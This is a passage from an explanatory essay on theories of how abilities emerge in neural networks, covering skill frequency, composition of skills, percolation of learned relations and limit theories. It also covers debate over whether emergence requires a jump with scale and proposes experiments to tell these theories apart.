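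A more demanding test used the smallest Pythia model. The researchers grouped 10,000 tokens by how training on each would adjust the parameters, assuming that similar adjustments indicate the same skill. One group consisted of continuations of numerical sequences. If the theory is right, the size of the kth largest group should be proportional to 1/k^1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory's prediction but also with quite different exponents.

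The theory also predicts how fast loss should fall with more training. If loss falls with parameters as 1/N^α, it should fall with training data as 1/D^(α/(α+1)). A formula that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models has an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, which implies 0.25 for data, but the fitted value is 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory predicts the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates the benefit of more training steps. The paper offers an alternative, the Domino model, in which the exponents for parameters and training steps are equal, but does not claim that this model fully describes scaling.

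Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. They also acknowledge that larger networks learn more from each example, so a developer can trade parameters for data to some extent. Their equations rule out this trade, because the model learns only the skills that fit within both its parameter limit and its data limit.

### Abilities that combine several skills

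The frequency theory treats skills as independent, but many abilities need several skills at once. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this with image generators. Each training image showed a large or small, red or blue circle or triangle, and was paired with a code for these properties. The researchers left some combinations out of the training data and then asked the generators to produce them.

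They measured accuracy as the product of three probabilities, one each for the correct shape, colour and size. Suppose a generator gets the shape and colour right with probability 0.95 but the size with probability 0.1. Its accuracy is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.09.

If the model then learns to control size equally well, accuracy rises to 0.86. Most of the necessary learning happened earlier, but the model can combine the components only once it has learned the last one.

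Multiplying probabilities gives the same kind of curve as exact-match scoring, so part of the suddenness comes from the measure. The requirement that every property be correct is still real, because a large blue triangle does not satisfy a request for a small one. Combinations further from the training data appeared later, and those involving rarer properties needed much more training. The variables that mattered in these experiments were the amount of training and the frequency of each property. Okawa and colleagues caution against applying the results directly to large models.

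*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives scale a more explicit role. It treats language as a network linking passages of text to the skills needed to understand them. For example, a reader needs grammar, an understanding of "because" and some knowledge of demonstrations to work out who "they" refers to in a sentence about councillors, demonstrators and a feared riot. The theory assumes that each passage draws on a random set of k skills and that multiple-choice questions can show whether the model has understood it.

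Arora and Goyal do not explain why larger models predict text better. They assume that loss follows the three-part formula mentioned earlier, which for Chinchilla is

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The last two terms make up the excess loss, which the theory assumes closely tracks the model's mistakes in understanding. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten roughly halves the excess loss.

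The main result of one such theory concerns combinations of skills. Suppose a model makes mistakes on at most 10 per cent of passages. If the passages are joined in random pairs, at most 20 per cent of the pairs contain a mistake. A larger model with half the error rate makes mistakes on at most 5 per cent of passages, so at most 10 per cent of pairs contain a mistake. Its guaranteed performance on pairs of skills is therefore at least as good as the smaller model's on single skills. Halving the error again gives the same guarantee for groups of four.

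| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Size of skill group with the same guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1× | 1 |
| 10× | 10× | 100× | 2 |
| 100× | 100× | 10,000× | 4 |

The number of possible groups grows much faster than this. Ten thousand skills form about 4 × 10¹⁴ groups of four, more than 20 times the 18 trillion tokens used to train Qwen2.5. A model competent in a fair share of those groups must therefore handle many that were absent from its training text.

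Arora and Goyal's theory gives no particular reason to expect a jump. They think that most abilities improve gradually, and suggest the term "slow emergence". Performance on combinations of skills lags behind performance on the individual skills. The theory guarantees only a minimum level of performance, so real models may do better.

Parameters and tokens can partly replace each other in this theory because both lower the loss. A model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, has an excess loss of about 0.083 from its limited size and 0.163 from its limited data. Halving the total of about 0.247 with more data alone would take about 150 times as much data. Extra parameters alone could not halve it, because the loss from limited data is more than half the total.

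The content of the text also matters, because at the same error rate, passages that require more skills give stronger guarantees about each skill. If a model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of passages, the basic method guarantees nothing when each passage uses two skills, but its guarantees get stronger with four, eight and 16. Arora and Goyal infer that a college textbook should teach skills more effectively than a primary school one, provided loss falls equally fast on both. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

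### Learned relations that join up

Suppose a model reads that a man can walk, that a man can be stoic and that a lawyer can walk. It has never read about a stoic lawyer, but it can infer that lawyers can be stoic by following the links from lawyer to walking, from walking to man and from man to stoic. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that some abilities appear when enough links of this kind join up.

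Percolation theory describes how connections spread through a network. When links are few, they form many small, separate groups. Above a certain density, one group grows to include a large share of the network. With E entities and K properties linked at random, this happens when the fraction of possible links that are present exceeds about

1/√(E × K).

Since there are E × K possible links, the number required is about √(E × K).

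To test the idea, Lubana and colleagues invented a language with English-like grammar and with 900 entities and 18,000 properties divided equally among ten classes, such as human beings. Each entity had a random 15 per cent of the properties in its class. They trained a small GPT-style transformer on new sentences at every step, mostly to write sentences freely, but also to unscramble them and to write ones containing given words.

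The model learned grammar within about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps, its accuracy on which subjects, verbs and objects belong together rose from almost zero to perfect, and it soon improved at the other two tasks. After roughly 10,000 steps, it began to apply descriptions correctly to entities it had never seen paired with them. It reached 30 to 35 per cent accuracy, whereas remembering the pairs in its training data would have given at most 20 per cent.

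In this experiment, the number of training examples is the control variable, and measures of correct grammar and correct pairings are the order parameters. The model's size stays fixed, so the result supports a role for the number of training tokens but not for the number of model parameters.

Lubana and colleagues then varied the number of properties, K. If the threshold depends on √(E × K), quadrupling K should double the training needed, and the point at which the model began to generalise descriptions shifted as predicted. On unscrambling, however, the transition shifted with K^1.5, so quadrupling K required eight times as much training. The researchers could not explain this exponent, which rose to almost 2 when they doubled the number of entities.

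The theory predicts how the transition point shifts better than it predicts where that point is. Each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so about 400 links, or 0.25 per cent of the possible pairs, should be enough for the model to generalise. But the model could have seen up to 15 per cent of the pairs by the time it began to do so. It may need many examples to learn each link, or a long time to learn how to use the links, and the formula includes neither factor.

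Percolation also produces a threshold without an immediate leap, because the largest group grows continuously from zero once the density passes the critical value. An ability that needs several connected skills rises more steeply. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) combines percolation with composition by treating a task as solvable when all the skills it needs lie in the largest group. In a large random network, the share g of skills in that group depends on the average number of links per skill, c:

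g = 1 − e^(−c × g).

The chance that four randomly chosen skills all belong to it is g⁴.

| Average links per skill (c) | Share in the largest group (g) | All four skills in the group (g⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

The group appears when c passes 1, but someone who tested only the four-skill task would probably notice nothing until c was well above 1. Averaging over tasks that need different kinds of skills gives a smoother curve.

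### Changing the data at a fixed size

All these theories allow a change in the data to produce an ability without a change in model size, so they are compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that burstier data leads to in-context learning. They differ on which change in the data should help and on what role model size plays.

| Theory | Change in the data that should help | Role of model size |
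|---|---|---|
| Frequency | More frequent use of the skill itself | A cause, which a better mixture can replace down to the size of one skill |
| Composition (Okawa and colleagues) | More examples of the weakest component | Left open |
| Composition (Arora and Goyal) | More text, or passages that each use more skills | A cause that acts through loss and is partly interchangeable with tokens |
| Percolation | More links between separate groups | A fixed background condition in the experiments |

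Architecture is a background condition in all four theories. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead makes it decisive. They define emergent intelligence as the performance a model approaches as its data, size and training steps all grow without limit. They argue that this limit exists only if, beyond some depth, no layer increases the distance between two inputs, and successive layers become more and more alike. If every layer could increase distances by 10 per cent, a difference between inputs could grow almost 14,000-fold over 100 layers.

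According to Shu and colleagues, models built like GPT-2 meet the theory's conditions for emergence and models built like GPT-1 do not. If so, scale would not be enough without a suitable architecture. But the theory defines emergence by what happens at infinite size, so it doesn't explain why an ability would appear at 13 billion parameters in particular.

### Whether emergence requires a jump

Krakauer and colleagues reject the definition of emergence by scale that these theories mostly assume. They argue that in complexity science, a system has emergent properties when a new and simpler description of it becomes possible. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from bulk quantities such as pressure, and once they know those, tracking the molecules wouldn't improve the prediction. A language model would have an emergent ability if its internal organisation formed a compressed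 representation of this kind and the model used it to perform the task.

On this view, emergence does not require a jump in performance, because a new organisation can develop gradually. Nor is a jump enough to establish emergence. A computer program may fail every test until the programmer adds its last line, but completing the program is not emergence. If training assembles an ability piece by piece in the same way, the score can jump even if the network has not found a simpler way to represent the problem.

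Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT as a possible case of emergence with no change of scale. This transformer, trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, appeared to form an internal picture of the board. They are cautious about the example because later work described the picture as a large collection of rules of thumb, and because they see only weak evidence that the model uses it. But they accept that scale can bring about emergence, and cite as a persuasive example unpublished work on image networks in which a reorganisation of the weights coincides with a change in how test error varies with model size.

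Krakauer and colleagues argue about what should count as "emergence", and their argument leaves open whether scale causes abilities. Suppose a model learns addition because its added parameters store a huge table of separate cases. They would not call this emergence, but the extra parameters would still have caused the ability. McKenzie's definition is broader and requires only that the whole have a property its parts lack. He writes that nobody has established that discontinuity is either necessary or sufficient for this.

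Havlík agrees that a jump with scale should not define emergence. He imagines researchers who build only models large enough to acquire every ability easily. They would see no thresholds, yet the abilities would still have causes. In Cheng and Novick's terms, size would be an enabling condition for these researchers. Havlík calls scaling essential but "not the only cause", and adds architecture, data, the learning process and the form of the prompt.

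Havlík nevertheless concludes that the abilities of neural networks are emergent, whereas Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete. He argues that nobody can deduce what a network will be able to do from the behaviour of its individual units, and that the only way to find out is to train it. This supports a claim about the limits of prediction, but it does not show that the network has reorganised itself. If researchers found a simple internal mechanism that reliably predicted an ability, it would satisfy Krakauer and colleagues but weaken Havlík's argument.

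### Experiments that could decide between the theories

To separate the effects of frequency and composition, researchers could train models of one size on two skills and on a task that combines them, then add examples of the weaker skill alone. The threshold for the combined task should fall if the weaker skill limits performance on it, but should not change if skills are independent units.

Testing percolation requires changing which links the model sees without changing how often it sees each word. For example, four entities and four properties can be linked so that each entity has two properties and each property belongs to two entities. The eight links can form either two separate groups, each with two entities and two properties, or a single ring through all eight items. Each word appears equally often in both arrangements. In the separate groups, the model has already seen every pair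 within each group, so it has no new pairs to infer. In the ring, there are eight unseen pairs, and the model could infer each one by following three links. Percolation theory predicts that the model will accept unseen pairs only if it was trained on the ring, whereas word frequency gives no reason to expect a difference.

Neither experiment would settle the role of size unless researchers repeated it with models of several sizes and many seeds. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sharp drops they saw in Pythia could be noise, since they had one run at each size. If larger models needed fewer examples of the ring to accept the unseen pairs, but small models eventually accepted them too, size and training data could substitute for each other in producing that ability, at least over the range tested. If small models never accepted pairs three links apart, however many examples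 they saw, some minimum size would be necessary under that training method.
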